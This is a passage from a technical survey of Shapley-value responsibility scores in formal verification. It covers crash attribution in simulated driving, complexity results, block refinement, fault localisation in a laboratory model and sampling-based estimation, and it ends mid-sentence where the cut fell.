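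These scores are the same as the policy-following scores with cars as players. In Mu and Najib's scores, a group keeps its strategies while the other cars improve theirs. The policy-following scores swap these roles, which leaves the Shapley values unchanged by the same argument that made forward importance the same for a specification and its negation. Both scores share the limitation that they depend on the strategies and not on the particular crash, so they do not use any evidence from the crash about whether the brakes would have worked. For example, if both cars brake and still collide, both score 0.

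Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, analysed single crashes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They call their measure the degree of responsibility, but it is a Shapley value divided by the total over all vehicles, not Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman's measure. For each time step of the observed run and each coalition of vehicles, they

1. start from the recorded positions at that step,
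2. let the coalition choose the safest actions for this one step while the other vehicles repeat their recorded actions,
3. let all vehicles act as safely as possible afterwards, and
4. compute the probability of a crash.

They add up the probabilities over all time steps and compute the Shapley values from these sums. The three test cases come from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's list of typical crash situations. The road is a grid of 8 to 12 cells, and vehicles always move as intended.

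| Crash | Scores | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a standing pedestrian while another car drives alongside | car that hits the pedestrian 1, other car 0 | 3.00 s |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, and a third vehicle is nearby | car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, third vehicle 0 | 88.49 s |
| A car leaving a petrol station merges into the path of a truck | car 1, truck 0 | 1.55 s |

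The scores are plausible, but Niu and colleagues do not compare them with the findings of human investigators or with other measures. The truck's score of 0 also depends on the available actions, because the model gives it no alternative to continuing in its lane. If the truck could have braked in time, it would have received part of the responsibility.

The third step of the procedure strongly affects the scores when the model has no randomness. The crash probability is then 0 for every coalition as long as the vehicles can still avoid the crash after repeating their recorded actions, and 1 once a crash is inevitable. Only the step at which the crash becomes inevitable can contribute to the scores. In the railway example, this step is the decision at s2, and s1 would score 0 even if the controller were safe at s3 and a different decision at s1 could have averted the accident. A vehicle that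 created a dangerous situation early on can likewise score 0 if others could still have avoided the crash. Niu and colleagues say that their method would have to be extended to handle a chain collision set off by one vehicle braking abruptly.

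## Exact computation, its limits and ways to shrink the problem

The railway scores came from a table of eight coalitions. Such a table is harder to fill in for a larger model, because more states make the game for each coalition slower to solve and more players mean more coalitions.

Adding states is usually manageable. The backward procedure for safety games takes time proportional to the number of transitions, so doubling the size of the model roughly doubles the work. Each additional player, however, doubles the number of coalitions. Thirty players have 2³⁰ coalitions, about 1.07 billion, and solving one game per coalition at one millisecond each would take about 12 days. If all 27,856 states in the induced chain of the bridge study were players, the number of coalitions would have 8,386 digits.

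Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann measured how computing time grows with the number of states and the number of players in three families of artificial models. Each player was a block of states, which they call an *actor*. With seven actors, and therefore 128 coalitions, computing time rose in proportion to the number of states, from 50,000 up to 500,000. With 100,000 states, it rose exponentially with the number of actors. They stopped at 500,000 states only because transferring a model of that size from the model checker to their program took four minutes.

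### How hard the three tasks are

An engineer may want to know whether a state's score is positive, whether it exceeds a threshold, or what exactly it is. Complexity theory classifies such tasks by how the time or memory they need grows in the worst case:

- *P* contains the yes-or-no tasks that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.
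- *NP* contains the yes-or-no tasks for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take much longer.
- *#P* ("sharp P") contains the tasks of counting all such solutions.
- *PSPACE* contains the yes-or-no tasks that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

A task is *hard* for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every task in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or #P-complete task.

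Here, a solution is a switching pair. Proving that s has a positive score only requires naming one coalition C and solving two games, one for C and one for C together with s. Computing the score requires accounting for all such coalitions.

| Score | Specification | Is it positive? | Does it exceed a threshold? | What is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | all four kinds | NP-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE | #P-complete |
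| Pessimistic | all four kinds | NP-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE | #P-complete |
| Optimistic | safety, reachability | in P | in P | polynomial time |
| Optimistic | Büchi | in P | in PSPACE | in #P |
| Optimistic | parity | in NP | in PSPACE | in #P |

The forward results come from Mascle and colleagues. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues proved the backward results for safety, and Baier, Klatt and colleagues proved those for the other specifications. In the last two rows, "in" marks an upper bound without a matching hardness proof, so faster algorithms may exist.

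The threshold column follows from two observations. Asking whether the score is positive is the special case with a threshold of 0, so the threshold task is at least as hard. A program can go through the coalitions one at a time and keep only a running total, which needs little memory but exponential time.

For the last column, Baier, Klatt and colleagues count a state's switching pairs. This total is enough for the Banzhaf value, but the Shapley value needs a separate count for each coalition size.

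More complicated specifications are harder still, because even a single game is difficult to solve. A *Streett* condition combines several requirements of the form "if requests recur forever, so do grants", and a *Rabin* condition is the negation of a Streett condition. Mascle and colleagues show that for both, deciding whether a forward score is positive is complete for a class that contains NP and is probably larger. For an arbitrary formula of linear temporal logic, solving one game can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

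### Where fast algorithms exist

Optimistic safety scores are easy to compute because only states that could have averted the failure alone have positive scores. Larger coalitions can therefore be ignored. The algorithm in the paper on general power indices solves the optimistic game for each state separately and divides the total of 1 equally among the states that succeed. Each game takes linear time, so the whole computation takes quadratic time. Since only states on the failing run can succeed, a run with 1,000 different states requires at most 1,000 games instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The same method works for reachability.

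For Büchi specifications, the states that matter may succeed only in combination, as in the shuttle example, where state a sends the shuttle through the depot to state b, and b sends it back to a. Baier, Klatt and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for every successful coalition that has at least two members and would fail if any one were removed. Exactly one member sends the system off the failing run, through a target state and back onto the run far enough along to reach the last member. The others only send it back to earlier points on the run, and together these jumps close the loop.

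This pattern gives an algorithm for deciding whether a state s has a positive score. The algorithm tries every pair of states that could be the first and last members of such a coalition. If s is one of the states that jump back, it also tries every point on the run that only s might jump over. In each case, it adds all other states that could help without making s unnecessary, then solves one game. The number of cases is polynomial, so the procedure runs in polynomial time.

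Parity specifications are different because a coalition may also have to jump forward to skip a state with a high odd number. If the run visited that state infinitely often, the loop would violate the specification. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for this case is an open question.

Even for Büchi specifications, the fast algorithm only determines which optimistic scores are positive. Baier, Klatt and colleagues construct a system with n pairs of states in which choosing one state from each pair always gives a minimal successful coalition. With 20 pairs, there are more than a million of these coalitions, so listing them all is impractical. The scores may still be easy to compute. If these were the only minimal coalitions, for example, each of the 40 states would score 1/40 by symmetry.

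### Why counting switching pairs is hard

In a slightly larger railway, a score can encode the answer to a difficult counting problem. Suppose a dispatcher whom the controller can't influence sends each train to u1, u2 or d.

| Switch | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| u1 | ✓, v1, v2 |
| u2 | ✓, v2 |
| v1, v2, d | ✓, ✗ |

The five switches are the players, and the dispatcher is adversarial. Every coalition without d fails, because the dispatcher can send the train to d, where Unsat sends it onto the unfinished line. A coalition with d succeeds exactly if it contains at least one end of each of the three tracks u1–v1, u1–v2 and u2–v2. Otherwise, Unsat controls both ends of one of these tracks and can run the train along it to the accident.

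The switching pairs of d therefore correspond to the sets of switches that touch every track between the two rows. Of the 16 sets, 8 do so: three with two members, four with three members, and the full set. The score of d is thus 3/30 + 4/20 + 1/5 = 1/2.

In a small network, one can list these sets by hand. For large networks with two rows of switches, counting them is #P-complete. Computing a score can therefore be hard even when it is easy to tell that the score is positive. For example, d has a positive score because it makes the difference when all the other switches have already joined.

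The published proofs use logical formulas instead of tracks. To show that deciding positivity is NP-hard, Mascle and colleagues translate a formula into a transition system so that a state has a switching pair exactly when some assignment of truth values makes the formula true. For the #P result, they use a variant in which each clause must contain exactly one true statement, and the number of assignments that meet this condition determines the score.

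The problem remains hard even after a failure has been observed. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues turn a forward safety problem into a pessimistic one by adding a new initial state that leads either to the old initial state or straight to a bad state. The failing run goes straight to the bad state. A coalition can then succeed only if it contains the new initial state. If it does, engraving has no effect on the rest of the system, which leaves the old forward problem.

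### Enumerating all coalitions

Exact computation on a particular model can take less time than the worst case. The simplest exact program solves the game for every coalition and adds up the weights of the switching pairs. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues found it faster to compute the minimal successful coalitions first. In the pessimistic version of the railway accident, these are {s2} and {s1, s3}. Every coalition that contains at least one of them succeeds and all others fail, so the program can look up the values instead of solving the same games again. Both steps can run in parallel on several processor cores.

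Baier, Klatt and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 30 players, whether these are single states or groups. Their timings on a MacBook Pro with an M2 chip and 24 GB of memory fit this estimate. A model with 22 players took 0.73 seconds and one with 27 took 25.93 seconds. The five extra players multiply the number of coalitions by 32, and the time rose by a factor of about 36. If the time doubled with each further player, 38 players would take about 15 hours and 53 players about 55 years.

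### Discarding states that cannot matter

The cheapest way to reduce the number of players is to remove states that certainly score 0. This leaves all other scores unchanged, which is a standard property of the Shapley value. The tool by Baier, Klatt and colleagues applies two tests before it looks at any coalition:

1. Discard every state with only one successor, since there is nothing to choose.
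2. Solve the game once with all states under Unsat's control and once with all states under Sat's control. Discard every state from which Sat wins the first game or loses the second.

The second test removes switches that the train can reach only when the outcome is already certain. If every track beyond a switch eventually leads to the destination, or every track leads to an accident, the switch's setting doesn't matter. The test needs only two games, and earlier versions of the tool did not include it.

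In a model of a large railway station, the two tests leave 27 of 84 states as players. In a model of generals who must either all attack or all stay put, they leave 38 of 60. They are much less effective on an artificial model with 999,002 states, where 332,999 players remain although only one has a positive score. The others have real choices and lie in regions where the outcome is still open, but their choices only determine which route the system takes to the state with the positive score. No test of a single state's transitions can detect that these choices don't affect the outcome.

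A similar test works for the policy-following scores of a trained controller. A state scores 0 if the highest and lowest probabilities of success that any policy can achieve from it are equal, because no decision there can then change the probability of success. A probabilistic model checker can compute both probabilities for all states in two runs.

Some states have nonzero scores even though the controller already takes an action there that an optimal policy could take, so discarding all such states would remove too many. In the example with the randomising controller, it would remove s1, which has a policy-following score of about 0.042.

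### Grouping states into actors

If too many players remain, the engineer can combine states into blocks, so that the number of coalitions depends only on the number of blocks. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues demonstrate this with the dining philosophers problem, in which neighbours at a table share forks and can all end up waiting for each other. Their model with four philosophers has 180 states, too many for the exact algorithm. After they grouped the states by whose turn it was, the computation took less than a millisecond and assigned all the philosophers equal responsibility for the deadlock.

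Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann derive blocks automatically from the program that describes the model, and give three methods for doing so.

A *value-based actor* contains all states that share the same values of chosen variables. In one example, two people drive from Malmö to Västerås, and the one who knows the way wants to sleep. The states are grouped by the hour, and only the hours starting at 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 13:00 have positive scores. She can sleep during the other hours because no decision made then can affect whether they arrive by 20:00.

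*Module-based actors* correspond to components of the program. They require a change to the model, because several components may be able to act in the same state. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann add a scheduler that picks which component acts next. Each state then belongs to the scheduler, to one component or to an action that several components carry out together. The change does not affect whether the system can reach a bad state.

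With *action-based actors*, each action gets one score across all states. The construction replaces each state with a series of choices about whether to make a particular action available. One example is a puzzle box with three buttons and a display that starts at 0. The buttons add 2 to the number, multiply it by 6 and add 1, or square it, and the box opens if the display shows 60 after exactly 20 presses. Adding and squaring score 1/2 each. The multiplication button scores 0 because it always produces an odd number, and no button can make an odd number even again. For a maintenance policy, action-based actors could show whether using major repairs matters more than using minor ones, without scoring thousands of states.

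Automatic grouping is convenient, but small details of the model can shift the scores. In the original model of the dining philosophers, picking up a fork is a joint action of the philosopher and the fork. The scheduler decides which fork the philosopher takes by choosing this action, so it scores 1 and the philosophers score 0. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann changed the model so that each philosopher first chooses a fork and then picks it up. This reduced the scheduler's score to 0.5 and gave the other 0.5 to the components. In a model with three generals, a similar change reduced the scheduler's score from 1 to 0.08.

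The name of a block can also mislead readers about which component is responsible. In a protocol that sends a file over an unreliable channel, the states in which the sender waits for an acknowledgement scored 2/3, although the sender has no choice there. Grouping the states by the channel's status as well showed that the choice belonged to the channel, which could lose the data at that moment. Similarly, if an engineer grouped a robot's states by speed, the "high speed" block could score high because of what another vehicle does at those times.

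### Why block scores do not add up

Combining states into blocks changes the question, because all states in a block must join a coalition together. One example is the pessimistic version of the railway accident, where the minimal successful coalitions are {s2} and {s1, s3}.

| Blocks | Block scores | Sums of the members' individual scores |
|---|---|---|
| {s1, s3} and {s2} | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
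| {s2, s3} and {s1} | 1 and 0 | 5/6 and 1/6 |
| {s1, s2} and {s3} | 1 and 0 | 5/6 and 1/6 |

In the first row, s1 and s3 gain because they now join coalitions together. In the second row, the score of s1 falls to 0 because s1 was useful only in coalitions that contained s3 but not s2, and grouping s2 and s3 rules these out. A state can therefore score 0 in a coarse analysis and have a positive score in a finer one, even if its own block stays the same.

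Baier, Klatt and colleagues also warn that a block with a score of 0 can contain members with positive individual scores. In their three-player example, one player is on its own and scores 1/4. The other two form a block that scores 0, although their individual scores are 1/2 and 1/4. These numbers cannot be correct, because with three players and values of 0 and 1, every Shapley value is a multiple of 1/6. The warning is valid, but the effect requires some other block to have several members, as in the second row of the table.

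### Refining the blocks automatically

The same observation makes it possible to use blocks to find exactly which states have positive scores. Baier, Klatt and colleagues prove that if every block with a positive score contains only one state, no state in the remaining blocks has a positive score, however large those blocks are.

To see why, suppose a state s is in a block that scores 0, and a coalition C fails without s but succeeds with it. If we expand C and s to the full blocks that contain them, the coalition still succeeds, since adding players never turns success into failure. We can then remove all blocks that score 0, including the one that contains s, without changing the result, because these blocks never make a difference. Only blocks with a single state are left, and all of these states were already in C. So C must have succeeded without s, which contradicts the assumption.

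The refinement algorithm keeps splitting blocks until this condition holds:

1. Start with a coarse partition, for example one block that contains all states.
2. Find all blocks that turn some coalition of other blocks from failing to succeeding.
3. If all of these blocks contain only one state, stop and return those states.
4. Otherwise, split at least one of the larger ones and go back to step 2.

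Each split increases the number of blocks, so the algorithm always stops, at the latest when every state is its own block. Step 2 still has to examine coalitions, but of blocks rather than individual states, so the method saves time if it finds the important states before splitting off many unimportant ones.

Which state to split off is a matter of choice, and Baier, Klatt and colleagues propose the *frontier heuristic*. Let B be a block that makes a coalition C succeed. The heuristic proceeds as follows:

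1. Find all states from which Sat can win if she controls C.
2. Find all states from which she can win if she controls both C and B.
3. Let Δ be the set of states that are in the second set but not in the first.
4. The frontier consists of all states in B that lie in Δ and have a transition to a state outside Δ.
5. Split one frontier state off from B.

A frontier state is one from which the play can leave the region whose outcome depends on B. For safety and reachability, the frontier always contains at least one state with a positive score, but it can also contain irrelevant states, such as one reachable only through an earlier state where the failure could already be averted. If Sat controls the earlier state, she doesn't need the later one; otherwise, Unsat can go straight to the bad state. For Büchi specifications, the frontier can be empty, in which case the heuristic uses any state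 of B in Δ.

### A worked example with ten states

Baier, Klatt and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a safety problem with the states s0 to s9 and a bad state ✗. All eleven states start in one block. If there are several frontier states, the algorithm picks the one with the lowest number.

| Round | Block to split | Coalition it joins | Δ | Frontier | Split off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all states | ∅ | s0–s3, s5, s6, s8 | s3, s6, s8 | s3 |
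| 2 | all except s3 | ∅ | s0–s3, s5, s6, s8 | s6, s8 | s6 |
| 3 | all except s3, s6 | ∅ | s0, s1, s2 | s2 | s2 |
| 4 | all except s2, s3, s6 | {s6} | s0–s3, s5, s6, s8 | s8 | s8 |

At the start of round 3, the large block can still succeed alone because it contains s2. State s6 makes no difference yet, since it can help only in combination with s8, which is in the same block as s2. (The paper lists s6 as making a difference here, which contradicts the large block's success on its own, but this does not affect the outcome.) After round 3 separates s2 from the large block, the block needs s6 to succeed, so s6 becomes relevant.

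After round 4, the remaining block of seven states no longer makes a difference to any coalition, so the algorithm stops. Only s2, s3, s6 and s8 have positive scores, so the final calculation needs 16 coalitions. The partitions used during the search had one to five blocks and required at most 62 coalitions in total, compared with 2,048 if all eleven states had been treated as players.

The minimal successful coalitions are {s2}, {s3} and {s6, s8}. With four players, a switching pair has weight 1/4 if its coalition is empty and 1/12 if the coalition has one member. Adding s2 makes ∅, {s6} and {s8} successful, so s2 scores 1/4 + 2 · 1/12 = 5/12, and s3 scores the same. Adding s6 makes only {s8} successful, and adding s8 makes only {s6} successful, so each scores 1/12.

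### How much refinement saves

Baier, Klatt and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine models, on the same MacBook Pro as above. They limited each computation to 60 seconds and averaged over ten runs. The next table shows the results when the algorithm starts with a single block. The players are those left after the pre-processing tests or after grouping.

| Model | States | Players | Players with a positive score | Without refinement | With refinement |
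|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers | 36 | 22 | 22 | 0.73 s | 0.91 s |
| Railway station | 84 | 27 | 24 | 25.93 s | 7.65 s |
| Generals | 60 | 38 | 20 | over 60 s | 0.96 s |
| Medical laboratory | 1,715,201 | 53 | 2 | over 60 s | 23.14 s |
| Clouds | 999,002 | 332,999 | 1 | over 60 s | 1.73 s |
| Complex clouds (Büchi) | 999,999 | 857,136 | 4 | over 60 s | 3.01 s |
| Large frontier (two models) | 41 | 39 | 21 | over 60 s | over 60 s |
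| Almost empty frontier | 101 | 100 | 1 | over 60 s | over 60 s |

The two cloud models show the largest gains. They are artificial, with large regions of irrelevant states around a few important ones, the case the algorithm was designed for. The gain for the railway station is smaller because 24 of its 27 players matter. Every philosopher state has a positive score, so refinement can't remove any of them and only adds about 0.2 seconds.

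The last two rows show stress tests in which the frontier includes many irrelevant states, so choosing a frontier state at random produces many useless splits. Baier, Klatt and colleagues also tried variants that prefer frontier states with many transitions into the region where Sat has already won, or into the region where she still loses. Each large-frontier model timed out with every variant except one, which solved it in less than 0.3 seconds. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about which variant solved which model. According to the text, preferring transitions into the winning region worked for reachability, and preferring transitions into the losing region worked for safety. This is consistent with the proof that the frontier contains a relevant state.

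The model with an almost empty frontier took 66 milliseconds when the algorithm started with four random blocks and 13 milliseconds with five. But starting with five blocks tripled the time for the complex clouds, to 9.15 seconds, and increased the time for the generals to 4.90 seconds. An engineer whose model times out may therefore want to try several settings.

Ignoring the frontier and splitting off a random state from Δ failed on all nine models. This is surprising for the philosophers, because all 22 states must end up in separate blocks whatever the order, and the frontier heuristic separated them in less than a second. Part of the difference may therefore be due to the implementation.

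### Finding a fault in a laboratory model

The laboratory model combines grouping with refinement. Ten centrifuges test clean and infected samples. A sample soaks into a test strip at 2 or 3 centimetres per minute if it is infected, and at 0 or 1 if it is clean. After three minutes, the centrifuge reports an infection if the sample has covered at least 4 centimetres. By then, an infected sample has covered at least 6 centimetres and a clean one at most 3, so the test should always be correct.

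A model checker found that the system could report too many clean samples. The model had hundreds of lines of code and more than 1.7 million states, so it was too large to examine by hand. Grouping by modules reduced the number of players to 53, still too many to enumerate all coalitions. With refinement, the calculation took about 23 seconds. Centrifuge 5 and the scheduler each scored 1/2, and all other players scored 0.

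Centrifuge 5's code used "≤" instead of "=" to check whether three minutes had passed, so it could stop early. After one minute, an infected sample has moved only 2 or 3 centimetres, and the centrifuge reports it as clean.

The scores reduced the search from 53 candidates to two but did not identify which one was faulty. The scheduler scored as high as the centrifuge because it could have avoided the error by never sending samples there. The example is also favourable, since the fault lies in a single module and the other nine centrifuges do the same job correctly. If several modules had small faults that caused failures only in combination, more players would have positive scores, and the calculation would take longer.

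### Consequences for neural policies

Both grouping and refinement require a complete model, including the states that the trained policy never visits. The full bridge model has fewer states than the largest models in these experiments, but there may be no list of states for a robot that acts on camera images.

The tool by Baier, Klatt and colleagues also accepts only models without chance and computes only forward, optimistic and pessimistic scores. Policy-following values would need a different program. The proof behind refinement would still apply, because it requires only that adding players never lowers a coalition's value, which also holds for policy-following probabilities. The frontier heuristic relies on a clear division into winning and losing states, so it would need a replacement.

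A greater obstacle is that a neural policy may have many states that matter. When the values are probabilities, a state has a positive policy-following score if changing its decision alone raises the probability of success even slightly. A network that makes small mistakes in thousands of states therefore has thousands of relevant players, and refinement would separate them one by one. Requiring a minimum probability of success turns the values back into 0 or 1 and may leave fewer relevant states, but the scores then depend on that minimum.

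Exact computation is often feasible only with coarse blocks. Suppose an engineer wants to know in which years the bridge policy makes its serious mistakes. With one block for each of the 20 years, there are about a million coalitions, and the calculation takes 12 days if the model checker needs one second for each. Ten two-year blocks have only 1,024 coalitions, which take about 17 minutes. The result would show which period to examine but not which decisions within it to change. Splitting the highest-scoring block would also change the scores of the others.

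## Estimating scores by sampling

When a model has too many players to enumerate all coalitions, an engineer can estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of joining orders. The method comes from the study of voting power, and *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016) cites Mann and Shapley's 1962 work for it. Sampling is most useful for forward and pessimistic scores, since optimistic scores for safety and reachability are quick to compute exactly.

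### Drawing random orders

*Permutation sampling* works as follows:

1. Put the players in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely.
2. Start with the empty coalition and add the players one at a time in this order, solving the game after each addition.
3. Record the player whose arrival turns failure into success.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are m orders.
5. Estimate each player's score as the share of the m orders in which it made the switch.

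In the pessimistic version of the railway accident, suppose the first random order is s1, s3, s2. The coalition {s1} fails and {s1, s3} succeeds, so the program records s3. It records s2 in four of the six possible orders, so the share for s2 approaches its exact score of 2/3 as m grows.

### How many orders are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent random numbers can stray from its expected value. For a state s, let each order count as 1 if s makes the switch and 0 otherwise. The expected value is the Shapley value of s, and after m orders the inequality gives

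Pr(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²).

To keep this probability below δ, it is enough that

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), keeping the error below 0.05 requires 738 sampled orders, and keeping it below 0.01 requires 18,445. The formula does not depend on the number of states.

It does matter if the estimates for all n states must be accurate at once. The probability that at least one of them is off by ε or more is at most n times the bound for a single state, so ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2n/δ). Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui (2021), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games*, prove both bounds for voting games, along with one for the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of all the individual errors. It equals the largest error in the combined score of any group of players. Their proofs for this algorithm need only one switching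 player per order, so they carry over to states. For 1,000 states and 95% confidence, the bounds require these numbers of orders:

| What must be accurate | Error below 0.05 | Error below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The score of one state chosen in advance | 738 | 18,445 |
| The scores of all 1,000 states | 2,120 | 52,984 |
| The summed scores of every possible group of states | 139,229 | 3,480,715 |

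An engineer who picks a single group before sampling needs only the numbers in the top row, because the group's summed score equals the share of orders in which one of its members makes the switch. This sum is not the score the group would get if it were treated as a single unit.

### Finding the switch by bisection

Adding 1,000 states one by one can mean solving up to 1,000 games for each order. Far fewer are enough when values are 0 or 1 and adding players never lowers them, because the coalition then goes from failing to succeeding only once in each order. A program can find the switching state by bisection:

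1. Solve the game for the first half of the order.
2. If this coalition succeeds, the switching state is in the first half. Otherwise, it is in the second half.
3. Cut that half in two, and solve the game for everyone up to the new midpoint.
4. Continue until only one state is left.

This takes about log₂ n games per order, or 10 for 1,000 states. The 52,984 orders in the table require about 530,000 games, which take nine minutes at one millisecond per game. Adding the states one by one could take almost 15 hours.

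Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues prove that each order has exactly one switching state, but they use this only to show that the scores sum to 1. The stochastic algorithm in their 2024 tool samples coalitions instead of orders, and the paper does not mention bisection. Baier, Klatt and colleagues say their newer tool covers the earlier implementations, but the pipeline they list includes only enumeration and refinement.

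### The 2024 experiments

For each coalition size i from 0 to n − 1, the stochastic algorithm draws random coalitions and measures the fraction in which adding s turns failure into success. It then multiplies this fraction by the number of coalitions of size i and by the weight pᵢ of the chosen power index. The paper gives the number of coalitions as (n choose i), which is correct only if the draws may include s; if they exclude s, the number is (n − 1 choose i). For the Shapley value, each size has the same total weight, so each should get the same number of samples.

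This method also works for the Banzhaf value and every other general power index, whereas permutation sampling as described above estimates only the Shapley value. This method's disadvantage is that a direct implementation has to solve many games, one for each remaining state, to find which of those states would make a single failing coalition succeed.

Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues tested the algorithm on a MacBook Pro with an M2 chip. They sampled each model for 1, 10 and 60 seconds, repeated each run 20 times, and measured the standard deviation of the estimates from a reference value.

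| Model | States | Samples in 60 s | Error after 1 s | After 10 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three generals | 20 | 117.2 million | 0.0017 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Three dining philosophers | 36 | 96.0 million | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Dresden railway switches | 54 | 76.5 million | 0.0009 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Five generals | 112 | 3.6 million | 0.0166 | 0.0049 | 0.0019 |
| File transfer, 4 chunks | 173 | 41.8 million | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
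| Simple message protocol | 297 | 1.8 million | 0.0304 | 0.0091 | 0.0038 |
| Five dining philosophers | 393 | 1.9 million | 0.0135 | 0.0049 | 0.0022 |
| File transfer, 16 chunks | 886 | 3.8 million | 0.0087 | 0.0028 | 0.0011 |
| Anonymous message routing | 1,198 | 2.2 million | 0.0120 | 0.0041 | 0.0018 |
| Eight generals | 1,280 | 0.3 million | (0.0909) | 0.0242 | 0.0104 |

Ten times as much sampling reduces the error to roughly a third, as expected if the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Larger models tend to have larger errors because each sample takes longer, but the number of states only roughly predicts the error. For example, the file transfer model with 886 states has a smaller error than the message protocol model with 297.

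The errors are large relative to the scores. In a model with 1,280 states, the average score is at most 0.0008, and the error for the eight generals is still 0.0104 after a minute. A one-minute run could find a few states with large scores but could not rank the rest. For the larger models, the reference value is the average of the 60-second runs, because computing the exact scores is infeasible. The reported error for these models therefore measures how much the runs differ from one another, and would not reflect an error common to all of them.

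The brackets in the table mark insufficient coverage. This algorithm's estimates need not sum to 1, and Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues treat a sum consistently well below 1 as a warning that the program has drawn too few coalitions. Permutation sampling gives no such warning, because its shares sum to 1 after any number of orders.

Grouping states helped more than sampling for longer. A file transfer with 64 chunks has 5,192 states, and a minute of sampling did not cover them. Grouping the states by the chunk in progress left 64 players, and one second of sampling then gave an error of 0.0006.

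### Small scores and close ranks

If 1,000 states share the blame equally, each scores 0.001, so an error bound of 0.01 is ten times each score. The bound is cautious here, because rare events vary less than Hoeffding's inequality assumes. After 52,984 orders, each state has made the switch about 53 times, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the typical error is about 0.00014. Ranking the states is still meaningless, because their counts will range from about 30 to nearly 80 by chance, making some states appear more than twice as important as others.

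Sampling can also miss small scores. In the variant of the railway where 100 interchangeable switches replace s3, the formula given earlier gives each switch a pessimistic score of 1/(101 · 102), or about 0.0001. In a sample of 18,445 orders, each switch changes the outcome 1.8 times on average and has about a 17% chance of never changing it. The estimated score would therefore be zero for about 17 of the 100 switches, although all 100 have the same positive score.

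Sampling cannot prove that a state's score is 0, although a single order in which the state makes the switch proves that its score is positive. If a state never makes the switch in m sampled orders, its score is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. Ushioda and colleagues note that even approximating voting power to within a constant factor is intractable unless P = NP. The same is true of pessimistic scores, because such an approximation would distinguish zero from positive scores, which is NP-complete. An engineer who needs to prove that a state's score is 0 has to use an exact method such as refinement.

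The number of orders needed to rank two states correctly depends mainly on the gap between them. Let a and b be their scores and d the difference. The estimated difference has a variance of (a + b − d²)/m, so putting them in the right order with a probability of about 97.5% takes roughly

m = 3.84 · (a + b − d²) / d².

With five switches in place of s3, s1 scores 0.357 and s2 scores 0.524, and about 120 sampled orders are enough to tell which is higher. With 100 switches, the scores are 0.490 and 0.500, and telling them apart with the same confidence takes about 39,000 orders. No number of orders can rank two states with equal scores, so it is better to report a tie than to keep sampling.

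### Getting more out of each order

*Stratified* sampling divides the orders into classes and samples each class separately. It reduces the error if a state's marginal contributions are similar within each class. In the railway accident, s2 always makes the switch if it joins first or second and never if it joins third, so grouping the orders by its position removes all randomness from its estimate. A program can cover every position for every state by using all n rotations of each random order. For example, the order s1, s2, s3 also gives s2, s3, s1 and s3, s1, s2. Two of these three orders record s2, which gives its exact score of 2/3.

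How much stratification helps depends on the game. *Fair Reward Distribution in Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2023), which uses permutation sampling to divide rewards among the members of a computer network, predicts that it would not help much there. Stratification will also do little to improve estimates for states whose effect depends on which other states have joined rather than how many.

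Ushioda and colleagues propose a more efficient algorithm for voting games in which each player has a known number of votes. If a player switches the outcome in some order, a player with more votes would also have switched it in the same position. The algorithm uses this to divide the credit for each order among several players. It then needs only about 19,000 orders to estimate all players' scores to within 0.01 at once, however many players there are.

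States rarely have such a fixed order of strength. Suppose switches a and b can prevent an accident together, and so can c and d, but no other pair can. Replacing a with c in {a, b} leaves a pair that can't prevent the accident, and so does replacing c with a in {c, d}, so neither a nor c is stronger than the other. Even when a complete order exists, an engineer who knows it already has the ranking and lacks only the sizes of the scores.

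### When values are probabilities

With a policy-following value function, many states in the same order can each raise the probability of success a little. There is no single switching state for bisection to find, so the program must evaluate every coalition along the order. It then averages each state's marginal contributions instead of counting switches.

Hoeffding's inequality still applies, with errors measured relative to the total v(N) − v(∅), because no marginal contribution can exceed it. For the bridge policy with one block per year, keeping the error below 5% of the total for all 20 blocks requires 1,337 orders. Each order contains 19 coalitions besides the empty and the full one, so at one second per coalition the calculation takes about seven hours instead of 12 days. But an error of 5% of the total is as large as the average block's score. Keeping the error below 1% would require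 33,424 orders and up to 635,000 coalitions, which saves little compared with evaluating all of the roughly one million.

### When the values come from rollouts

If there is no model to check, the engineer can estimate v(C) from *rollouts*, which are simulated runs of a policy in its environment. The scores then contain noise from both the choice of orders and the rollouts.

Suppose the program uses m orders for state s and r independent rollouts for each value. The variance of the estimated score is

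(σ² + τ²/r) / m.

Here σ² is the variance of the true marginal contribution from one order to another. The rollout noise τ² is the average of v(C)(1 − v(C)) + v(C ∪ {s})(1 − v(C ∪ {s})) over the orders, where C contains the players that joined before s. Each order takes 2r rollouts, so a budget of B rollouts gives a variance of

2(rσ² + τ²) / B.

This is smallest for r = 1, because repeating a rollout for the same coalition reduces only the rollout noise, while a rollout for a new order also reduces the noise from sampling orders.

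For the randomising railway controller and state s2, σ² is about 0.0022 and τ² about 0.088. If the best actions for each coalition are already known, a standard error of 0.01 takes:

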